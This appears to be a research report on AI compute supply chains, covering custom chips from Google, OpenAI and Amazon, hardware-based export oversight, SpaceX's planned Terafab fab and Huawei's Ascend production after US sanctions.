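The table follows one chip of each company from the first idea to the finished package.

| Step | Google: TPU | OpenAI: Jalapeño | Amazon: Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the chip does | Google | OpenAI | Amazon |
| Turning that into a printable layout | With Broadcom or MediaTek | With Broadcom | Amazon, with outside design firms |
| Making the chip | TSMC | TSMC, perhaps later Samsung | TSMC |
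| High-bandwidth memory | Bought in | Bought in | Bought in |
| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC |
| Nvidia chips | Still buys them, mainly for cloud customers | Still depends on them | Still buys them, mainly for cloud customers |

Only Google has clearly escaped dependence on Nvidia. If Nvidia refused to supply it tomorrow, Google would lose some cloud business but could keep training and running its own models. If TSMC refused to make their chips, Google, Amazon and OpenAI would all have to rely on the chips they already had. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory could do almost as much damage if all three refused to supply it.

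A company that designs its own chips also comes to depend on software suppliers that a buyer of finished chips never has to deal with. Engineers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) sell most of it. The US government restricted sales of such software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction that July.

Losing Nvidia as a chokepoint therefore matters less to a government that wants to stop a company's supply, because TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals, and an instruction to TSMC would cover them all. Export rules also apply to chips that AI companies design themselves. Google's Ironwood performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance of nearly 37,000, well above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of sales to China.

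Google's sale of TPUs to outsiders probably weakens control more than its own use of them. A company that Nvidia turned away in 2020 had few good alternatives. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and could presumably survive the loss of any one of them. A government that wanted to cut off such a customer's supply of finished chips would now have to involve companies that have only just started selling them.

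### Oversight built into chips

The location checks that Congress is considering would work inside the chip, so who designed the chip matters most for these checks. In Ansari's description, a trusted server sends the chip a new message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes less than four thousandths of a second, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

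Other proposals would go further. A meter on the chip would count its calculations. A licensing scheme would slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed if an authority did not renew its licence. In one design for an off-switch, thousands of tiny security circuits each control a part that the chip needs to function. Together, the circuits take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area.

These schemes all depend on the chip holding a secret its owner cannot copy and running control software its owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's H100 already has early versions of both features. Each chip has keys fused into it during manufacturing and checks that its control software has a valid signature before starting up. Nvidia added these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and Ansari considers them too weak against somebody with physical access to the chip. But Nvidia, which decides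 what goes into the chip, is not the company under inspection.

A company that designs the chips it uses specifies where the key goes, approves the control software, and knows the circuits better than any inspector. A signed answer then proves only that someone with the key replied, and the company being checked has the best opportunity to keep a copy of that key.

Ansari's analysis of threats is a poor fit for companies that design their own chips, because it assumes that commercial firms will mostly attack software and that only states will make changes at the design or foundry stage. Ansari argues that opening up finished chips one by one is impractical, even for a state that has thousands of them, whereas a flaw in the design spreads to the whole production run. A company that designs its own chips could introduce such a flaw without a state's resources. The problem arises even if the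 company acts in good faith, because a regulator can't tell an honest designer's chip from a dishonest one's by relying on what the chip reports.

### What would have to move to the foundry

The foundry is the natural candidate for another independent party, since all of these companies need one. Counting chips would be the simplest job to transfer. TSMC knows how many wafers it processes for each customer, and whoever tests and packages the chips knows how many work. They could report each working chip to a register, with a serial number and a delivery address.

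Giving each chip a secret key would be harder but feasible. The foundry, or an inspector in its testing hall, could make sure that each chip generated its own secret key internally, then record the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to forge them. This would work only if parties other than the user supplied the circuit that holds the secret key and approved changes to its control software. A regulator or an independent laboratory would be better suited to approving those changes than a foundry, which is badly placed to supervise software for years after delivery.

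The security circuit is the hardest part to check. A foundry receives a layout, the geometric pattern for every layer of the chip, and already runs automatic checks that the pattern is printable. It could refuse any AI chip that lacked an approved security circuit. But a chip can include the circuit without the rest of the chip depending on it, and with tens of billions of transistors, this is very hard to rule out from the layout alone. An examiner would need the logical design behind the layout, which companies treat as a trade secret. Broadcom, as a design partner, sees far more of its customers' designs than TSMC does as a foundry, so a design partner may be a better inspector for as long as the customer needs one.

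Existing proposals cover only parts of this. One of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews is a register that would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Ansari considers it achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Some of the proposals recommend open-source security circuits, which any designer could include and any outsider could study. The closest to a duty on foundries is a proposal for production controls modelled on the manufacturing rules for medicines. As Ansari describes them, none of the 20 would require foundries to install the keys or reject designs that lacked the required circuit.

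The American due diligence rule of 2025 already uses foundries as gatekeepers. A foundry applying it checks who designed the chip, how powerful it is and where it is going, but has no reason to check whether the chip can prove its location. The Chip Security Act concerns exported chips, so a chip that an American company designed and used at home would fall outside the bill's main purpose, even if TSMC had made it in Taiwan.

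The gap is fairly small at present. Google, Amazon and OpenAI are well-known American companies, and inspectors could visit their data centres, which Ansari counts among the methods that are ready today. When Google sells a TPU to another company, the chip's designer is again independent of its user, and a location check could be as trustworthy as one on an Nvidia chip. The gap would matter much more if a company designed chips for its own use and refused to let inspectors in. For instance, obligations placed on TSMC would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips if a Chinese foundry made them. If the user also owned the foundry, no independent party would be left in manufacturing to install the keys.

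## Terafab, a chip factory planned by an AI company

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, plans to own the factory that makes its AI chips as well as the data centres that use them. The project, Terafab, is a joint effort with Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs. If it succeeds, SpaceX won't need TSMC for the chips it makes there, and governments won't be able to rely on an independent foundry to count those chips or install keys in them. As of December 2026, Terafab consists of a research building under construction near Austin, a site in rural Texas, an outline agreement between the two companies and a place in ASML's delivery schedule.

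People run Terafab, and SpaceX says it is building the factory because of a shortage of chips. But SpaceX is also developing a platform called Macrohard to "create a fully AI-operated software company", according to the glossary of its *S-1/A*, the June 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing.

### The plan and the timetable

Musk announced Terafab in Austin on 21 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Terafab Fever Dream Exposes Reality of the AI Chip Crunch* (2026) quotes him calling it "the most epic chip-building exercise in history by far". The long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of electricity when running. That is about 3,300 times the power of xAI's Colossus data centre in March 2025. It is also about twice the power that the United States generates, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, and more than the world's current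 chip supply, according to E&E News' *Texas lands $17B SpaceX plant to bolster chip production*. SpaceX wants to put many of the chips in orbit and run them on solar power.

Terafab would make logic chips (processors) and memory and package them together on one site. Specialist companies usually do these jobs in different places, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (2026). Engineers on a single site could make a trial chip, package it with memory, test it and revise the design without shipping anything between countries. Combining these jobs also matters for oversight, because a company with only a logic fab would still depend on three memory makers and on another company's packaging lines. Terafab would replace all of these for the chips it made.

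Tesla broke ground in April on a research fab beside its car factory near Austin. SpaceX will build the first part of the main factory in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. The companies have settled little beyond that. "And then we got to figure out the rest," Musk said, according to SemiWiki. Intel joined in April, and the companies plan to use its newest manufacturing process, 14A. Terafab would make one type of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for SpaceX's satellites.

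The first phase would bring more than $16.8 billion in investment and 3,000 jobs, with a $30 million state grant, according to an August announcement from the Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). The finished plant would cover 100 million square feet. The world's largest building today, a complex in Chengdu, covers about 18.9 million, according to Fortune (2026). Manufacturing Dive reported that state records listed 2026 as the start of construction. A SpaceX subsidiary's applications for state support put the investment at $55 billion to $119 billion, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by capefearadvisors.

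None of these sums comes near the cost of a terawatt a year. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that building that much chipmaking capacity would cost between $5 trillion and $13 trillion. If output rose in proportion to spending, $16.8 billion would buy between 1.3 and 3.4 gigawatts a year, at best about a third of one per cent of the goal. This calculation is crude, partly because the cost of a first phase includes roads and power lines that later phases share. Still, 1.3 gigawatts is more than four times the power of Colossus in March 2025, so Terafab could supply a frontier AI developer even if it fell 99 per cent short of its goal.

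The timetable is also ambitious. In August Peddie described a schedule in which the research fab would make small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip by early 2027 and Grimes County would produce its first chips by late 2027. But the first EUV machine will not arrive until mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. It may then sit idle, because the research fab's shell will not be complete until late that year. SemiAnalysis expects installing the equipment to take another six months, so the research fab would start processing wafers in the first half of 2028.

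Musk told investors on 20 October that ASML and other toolmakers had sped up their shipments, and that the target for volume production at the main factory was the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the target highly aspirational, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Even if everything went to plan, the engineers would have only a few months on the research line before the main factory had to work.

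Musk's companies have a mixed record with projects like this. xAI built Colossus very quickly, but with equipment bought from other companies. Tesla's effort to make its own battery cells is a closer comparison, because Tesla had to master a manufacturing process. It promised 100 gigawatt-hours of batteries by 2023 but had only 18 in 2026, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Promised 100 GWh of Batteries by 2023* (2026), an analysis critical of Terafab. Tesla still buys cells from outside suppliers.

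### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX was more guarded in its prospectus, where misleading statements can make a company liable to its investors. It wrote that Terafab "may not be successful" and that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project. It also expected to keep buying "a significant portion of our compute hardware from third-party suppliers". Electrek (2026) reported that SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on "a general framework" and had yet to negotiate timelines, milestones and spending. SpaceX did not list the framework among its material contracts, according to capefearadvisors.

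*SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that companies list every conceivable danger in the risk section of a prospectus, including natural disasters. The phrase "may not be successful" is therefore weak evidence that Terafab will fail. The statement about third-party suppliers is stronger evidence because it describes what SpaceX expects to do, not what might go wrong.

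For now, SpaceX buys all its graphics processors from other companies by individual purchase order, and it has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. It also rents some compute from cloud providers. In October it was still building a training cluster of 440,000 Nvidia processors. Until Terafab produces chips in volume, a government could restrain SpaceX's AI work through Nvidia about as easily as if the project did not exist.

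### What Terafab would still have to buy

Terafab would depend on Intel for its manufacturing process. A modern process has more than a thousand steps, each with its own settings for temperature, gases and timing. Intel has never run its 14A process in volume, and in July 2025 it warned investors that it might abandon 14A if it could not find a large outside customer, so it had good reason to want Terafab's business. Once Terafab's engineers knew how to run the process, Intel could not easily take that knowledge back, but they would need Intel's help again for the next generation of the process.

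The Intel licence would not cover everything Terafab is meant to make. Intel left the ordinary computer memory (DRAM) business in 1985, so it is an unlikely source for a high-bandwidth memory process. SpaceX would have to develop its own process or license one from a memory maker, possibly one of the firms it hopes to stop buying from.

To use 14A, Terafab would also have to buy machines from ASML. Intel designed the process around ASML's newest model, High-NA EUV, which gathers light over a wider angle to print finer lines. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with these machines. Intel plans to use them in high-volume manufacturing in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, so Terafab could not learn from years of Intel's experience.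 Each machine costs close to $400 million, about twice as much as a standard EUV machine.

The table lists Terafab's main outside needs and the likely effect if suppliers cut it off once the factory was running.

| What Terafab needs | Main suppliers | After a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A process for making logic chips | Intel | The existing line keeps working, but the next node is much harder |
| A process for making memory | A licence, or its own research | The same |
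| EUV machines | ASML | Installed machines run until they need parts or servicing |
| Machines for etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | The same |
| Masks (the plates that carry each layer's pattern) | Blank plates from Hoya and AGC | Existing designs continue until the masks wear out |
| Wafers, photoresist and gases | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and many others, often Japanese | Production stops when stocks run out |
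| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | New designs become much harder |
| Experienced staff | Mostly people trained at other chipmakers | Existing staff can stay, but may be hard to replace |

A company that owns a fab therefore has more suppliers to deal with than one that buys finished chips. Nvidia's customers can leave the supply of photoresist to TSMC, but Terafab's managers would have to secure it themselves, along with hundreds of other materials and spare parts. A shortage of any one of them could stop production. Most of the firms in the table are American, Dutch or Japanese, so a few allied governments could still stop the factory if they acted together.

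Staff may be as hard to find as machines. According to Live in the Future, Terafab's first director came from the factory where Intel runs 18A, the process before 14A. In July 2023 TSMC blamed delays at its first Arizona fab on a shortage of American workers who could install its equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. SpaceX will need the same kind of workers but has no Taiwanese workforce to bring over.

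A government could use ASML's order book to help estimate what Terafab could produce. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024, and the press knew about Terafab's first machine some eight months before its delivery date. If one machine exposes 75 wafers an hour for 90 per cent of the year, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the machine could handle about 30,000 wafers a year. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest AI processors, so if half of them worked, the factory could make nearly 900,000 usable ones a year. These are round figures for the industry, not for Terafab, and the rest of the factory would have to process wafers as fast as the EUV machine.

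A government could thus work out a fab's maximum output by counting its EUV machines, but the maximum for even one machine is more than four times the number of chips in Colossus in March 2025. A fab owner with a few working EUV machines could fill a very large data centre without buying another machine. If a government waited until then, it would have to rely on restricting servicing and materials. Restricting servicing could be effective, because EUV machines need regular servicing by ASML's engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable those at TSMC.

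### Why chipmakers specialised

Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed their chips and made them in their own factories. After TSMC opened in 1987, firms such as Nvidia could grow without owning factories. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies could make chips at the most advanced node. Rising costs have since left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel able to do so.

A fab costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. For example, a $20 billion fab that loses its value over five years costs its owner $4 billion a year before materials and wages. If it can process 50,000 wafers a month, that comes to about $6,700 a wafer when the fab is full and $13,300 when it is half empty. A foundry can fill its lines with orders from many customers, whereas Terafab would depend mainly on SpaceX and Tesla. Live in the Future calculates that Terafab would have to use at least 70 per cent of its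 capacity to break even.

This argument for specialisation is currently weaker than usual, because AI companies want more chips than foundries can make, and SpaceX could probably use everything Terafab produced. The argument is also about profit, and a company that feared losing its chip supply might willingly pay twice the market price for chips that nobody could withhold.

Money does less to shorten the time needed to build a fab and start production. TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later, using a process it had already run for years in Taiwan. To meet Musk's target, Terafab would have to do the same in little more than two years, with a process new to everyone.

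Raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the hardest part to speed up. In the simplest model, fatal defects land on the wafer at random, and a chip works only if it has none. The expected yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

An AI processor may cover 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area that today's standard lithography machines can print in one exposure. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of such chips work, or 27 out of 60 on a wafer. With 0.5 defects, which is plausible for a young process, fewer than 2 per cent work, or about one chip per wafer. At that same defect rate, 61 per cent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work. Real yields for large processors are better because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones,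 but large size still lowers them considerably.

Engineers reduce defects by processing wafers, working out why chips failed and adjusting the line. Foundries have usually started a new node with phone chips, which they can sell while yields are still poor, and moved to large processors later. Terafab might be able to start with Tesla's chips for cars and robots, if those chips are small enough.

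The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this kind of learning in memory chips in 1994. They found that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm doubled its total output, and that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. They also found that experience with one generation of chips helped only weakly with the next, so incumbents had to relearn a good deal each time, which is somewhat encouraging for a newcomer. Their data are old and cover only memory chips, so the exact figures may not apply to 14A.

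According to Tom's Hardware, new foundries in recent decades have either come out of established chipmakers or had government backing. It judged the Terafab plan "highly unrealistic" and at best a step towards partial vertical integration. Terafab's licence from Intel gives it some of the advantage of coming out of an established chipmaker, but Intel's 14A process is too new to come with much production experience. Even experienced chipmakers can struggle with a new process, as Intel did at 10 nanometres.

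### Intel's delays at 10 nanometres

In the early 2010s Intel had the most advanced chip factories in the world and made nearly all its main processors in them. It planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2016, but in July 2015 it postponed this to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it postponed volume production again, to 2019. It shipped a few 10-nanometre laptop chips in 2018, but with their graphics switched off. In the same year TSMC took the lead by starting volume production of its 7-nanometre process, which had about the same transistor density as Intel's 10-nanometre process.

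Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as in its previous generation, instead of the usual two. EUV machines were not ready for production, so Intel used immersion DUV, which needed as many as six patterning steps for some features. Intel was also changing other parts of the process, such as replacing copper with cobalt in some of the wiring, which made faults harder to trace. It could not raise yields on schedule despite having money, experienced engineers and a large business in older chips.

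The delay also held up Intel's designs, because Intel had designed its next processors for the new process. For years it sold updated versions of a 2015 design instead. Its main rival, AMD, had spun off its factories into GlobalFoundries in 2009. When GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nanometres in August 2018, AMD was able to concentrate its advanced work at TSMC, and by July 2019 it was selling 7-nanometre desktop processors. Intel had to wait for its own factory, though it later turned to TSMC as well for some of its most advanced chips.

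Intel's mistake may have been excessive ambition rather than vertical integration. It might well have kept to its schedule if it had attempted a smaller increase in transistor density. But Terafab is also ambitious, since it combines an unproven process with a new workforce and has to master memory and packaging at the same time.

A company cut off from outside chip suppliers would be worse off than Intel was, because it could not turn to TSMC if its own process failed. Intel's 10-nanometre process was about three years late. Frontier compute doubles every six months, so a company that started level with the frontier and went three years without new chips would end up with one sixty-fourth of the frontier's compute.

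### Free-electron lasers and X-rays

ASML would be Terafab's hardest supplier to replace, because ASML needed decades and a large network of suppliers to develop EUV machines. Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, are working on alternatives to parts of its technology.

Inside an ASML machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Its mirrors absorb most of this light before it reaches the wafer, so a more powerful source lets the machine process more wafers an hour. xLight, a company founded in 2021 whose executive chairman is Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to use a free-electron laser as the light source instead. An accelerator would bring electrons close to the speed of light and send them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets shake the electrons from side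 to side, which makes them emit light. That light gathers the electrons into bunches, which then emit in step and produce an intense beam.

xLight says its source would be up to four times as powerful as existing ones, and that a single source could serve up to 20 lithography machines. The physics is well established, as research laboratories have run free-electron lasers at EUV wavelengths for about two decades. The open question is whether one can run day and night in a factory. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to put up to $150 million into xLight in return for a stake. The company had not yet built a full prototype. It planned to install one at a research centre in Albany, New York, and to use it on wafers by 2028.

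xLight's free-electron laser is designed to replace the light source in ASML's lithography machines. If xLight succeeds, its customers will still have to buy the rest of the machine from ASML, including the mirrors and the stages that position the wafer, which would leave ASML's monopoly intact. Musk has also promoted free-electron lasers, but Terafab will use traditional EUV for now, according to Tom's Hardware. If Terafab later built its own free-electron laser, it would still need the rest of the machine from ASML.

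Substrate, a San Francisco company founded in 2022, wants to replace the whole lithography machine. It uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light and can in principle print very fine lines in one exposure. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised more than $100 million and published images of printed patterns with features 12 nanometres across, which it compared with the output of ASML's High-NA machines. It plans to use its machines in its own American fabs rather than sell them, and to make chips for customers starting in about 2028.

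Other companies have printed fine lines with X-rays before. IBM worked on X-ray lithography through the 1980s and into the 1990s and made working chips with it, but never brought it into mass production. X-rays are hard to focus, so IBM's masks had to carry patterns as small as those on the chip, which made flawless masks very difficult to produce. Ordinary masks carry patterns four or five times larger. When Substrate announced its results, it had said little in public about how its masks and optics worked and had not shown a working chip. Images of test patterns are only weak evidence that a machine can print dozens of layers, align each with the one below to within a few nanometres, and do this for thousands of wafers a week, as a factory must.

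Substrate would also need a complete manufacturing process, and would still have to buy wafers, design software, a suitable photoresist, and machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Lithography makes up only about a quarter of a fab's equipment spending, so even if Substrate succeeded at lithography, it would still need most of the suppliers in the table.

Substrate could nevertheless affect oversight more than xLight would, because it plans to use its machines itself. ASML is independent of every company that owns a fab, so a government can ask it who has bought machines and tell it to stop supplying a particular buyer. If an AI company developed lithography machines for its own fab, or bought a company that had, no outside supplier could cut off its supply of those machines or stop servicing them. The government would have to work through the makers of other chipmaking tools and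 the suppliers of materials, or give the company orders directly. The American government has at least some inside knowledge of Substrate, because one of the company's investors is In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that American intelligence agencies finance.

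## Huawei after it was cut off from foreign chipmakers

SpaceX is planning Terafab while its suppliers are still willing to sell to it. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had to replace its chip suppliers after the American government banned them from serving it. That makes it the closest precedent for a company bringing chipmaking in-house after being cut off. Huawei took almost three years to bring out another advanced phone processor. In 2026 it will produce perhaps 1.5 million AI chips, with less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. About two-fifths of those chips' combined computing power depends on foreign memory.

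### The phone business, 2019 to 2023

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Of Huawei's 92 core suppliers, 33 were American, according to *Semiconductors in China*, a timeline from the German think tank MERICS. But Huawei designed its own Kirin phone processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so the listing did not stop their production. In May 2020 the United States cut off that supply with a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made the last deliveries in mid-September.

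Huawei had used the sixteen months since the listing to build up stocks. Its inventories grew by 73 per cent during 2019, to 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion). The stocks delayed the effects of the cutoff before they ran down, and in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei sold more phones than any other company. In November 2020 it sold its budget brand, Honor, so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021. The sale of Honor explains part of that fall, but revenue at Huawei's consumer business still halved in 2021. Many of the phones it sold used older 4G chips that the American firm Qualcomm supplied under licence.

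Huawei survived because it also sold network equipment, which needs fewer cutting-edge chips. It could still spend 143 billion yuan on research in 2021, more than a fifth of its revenue. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a Kirin 9000S processor. The Chinese foundry SMIC made the processor at 7 nanometres with immersion DUV machines, about five years after TSMC reached that node. Huawei used a foundry that the American government could not order to turn it away, rather than building its own fab.

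### Who made the parts of the AI chips

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, puts shipments of Huawei's Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2025 chips were the 910C model, which joins two dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package.

Many of those dies came from TSMC, from which Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million in breach of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. The Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered all of them, even if packaging had spoiled one in five. Huawei also used Ascend dies that SMIC made in those years, so total shipments for the two years are weak evidence of what Chinese fabs could do by themselves.

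The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was almost entirely foreign. Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues found that 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls, and the deadline for complying with them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so those 7 million were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025.

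Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output of each chip model from the memory available for it. Two new models, the 950PR and 950DT, share the same processor dies, which should come mostly from SMIC.

| Model | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from stock |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
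| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About two-thirds of the units could therefore be Chinese in both processor and memory. They would provide a smaller share of the computing power, a little under 60 per cent, because Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 and a 950 to about 0.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate of smuggled memory is speculative, and expects the old stocks to run out during 2026.

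The total is uncertain as well. Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). That would be enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. Expected revenue fits the higher estimate of 1.5 million chips better. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), which would be $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips or $15,000 for 800,000. The 950PR, the most common model, cost about 60,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) at the start of the year.

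### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2,000 trillion. In 8-bit operations, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR higher, placing it between the H100 and its successor, the H200. A 950 working in 4-bit numbers is about as fast as an H100 working in 8-bit numbers, so it comes close to an H100 for developers whose models tolerate the less precise format. The choice of number format probably explains much of the disagreement.

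Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That ratio matters for national competition, but the absolute figure is more relevant to a government worried about a single company, because 880,000 H100 equivalents is more than four times the size of xAI's Colossus in March 2025. However, Huawei divides its chips among many customers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

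Huawei cannot satisfy its Chinese customers. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In October 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's own data, but that supply fell far short of domestic demand. Huawei gave no market shares, and Nvidia could sell very little in China by then.

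### Whether memory was the limit

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that HBM supply, rather than SMIC's capacity, limited Ascend output. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, and concluded that Huawei could not make even 1 million chips that year without more foreign HBM. They also noted that Chinese officials in trade talks at the time had asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

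Rough figures for SMIC support them. *Innovation under Pressure*, a 2026 American Affairs essay on China's chip industry, puts the capacity of SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai at roughly 70,000 wafers a month and cites an assumption of 30 good dies per wafer. SMIC does not publish its yields, but the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of 910C dies worked. A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, so this yield also implies about 30 good dies per wafer. At that rate, 1.5 million two-die chips would need 100,000 wafers, or about six weeks of SMIC's advanced production.

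Huawei has also made its dies smaller, and so easier to produce. Each die in the 950 covers about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the 910C. At the same defect density (D), the smaller area (A) would raise a 40 per cent yield to 58 per cent, according to the formula e^(−AD). The true gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, N+3, which is denser and probably less mature.

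Yet Huawei's executives blame a shortage of chipmaking capacity. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, told reporters in September 2026 that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited" and that Ascend chips draw on the same capacity as phone chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Phones do not use HBM, so Yu must have meant processor manufacturing. The 950PR also needs no HBM, so Huawei could make more of them if HBM were the only thing in short supply. Something else must be limiting its production, most likely SMIC's wafers, packaging or ordinary memory, which has also become scarce and expensive.

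Epoch AI also calls HBM the key bottleneck, but its model can't confirm this because it assumes that memory runs out first. Epoch AI treats its estimates of output from domestic memory as upper limits in case something else runs out sooner.

The claim therefore holds for 2025 and for only part of 2026. HBM still limits the 910C and the 950DT. Reuters, as relayed by Huxiu, reported that quoted prices for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because of HBM costs. Huawei partly escaped the limit by designing half of its 2026 output around a different kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the redesign and the remaining stocks allowed Huawei to go well past the million chips that Patel and colleagues thought out of reach.

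Because of the redesign, Huawei's 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the 910C. The chip is well suited to the calculation-heavy work of reading a model's prompt, but poorly suited to writing the answer, because it must then repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory.

Chinese memory production is growing, but it is behind schedule. Mujtaba reports in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT has delayed its HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, to the second half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power would stay at around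 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Larger clusters, repeated exposures and stacked chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips by optical cable and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's, so each calculation takes more than twice as much electricity. China can supply the power, but a company trying to stay unnoticed would find this method harder to use because its electricity consumption could draw attention.

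Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Its next system is to connect 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can no longer guarantee a full-speed connection between every pair of chips, so performance depends on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips.

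SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV machines with repeated exposures. Its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its newest chips. Production is also slow. The investment bank JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar nodes. This also slows improvements to the process, because engineers have to wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

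Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a 4-bit calculation costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's chip, but memory bandwidth costs about the same on both. The extra cost could therefore be small for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

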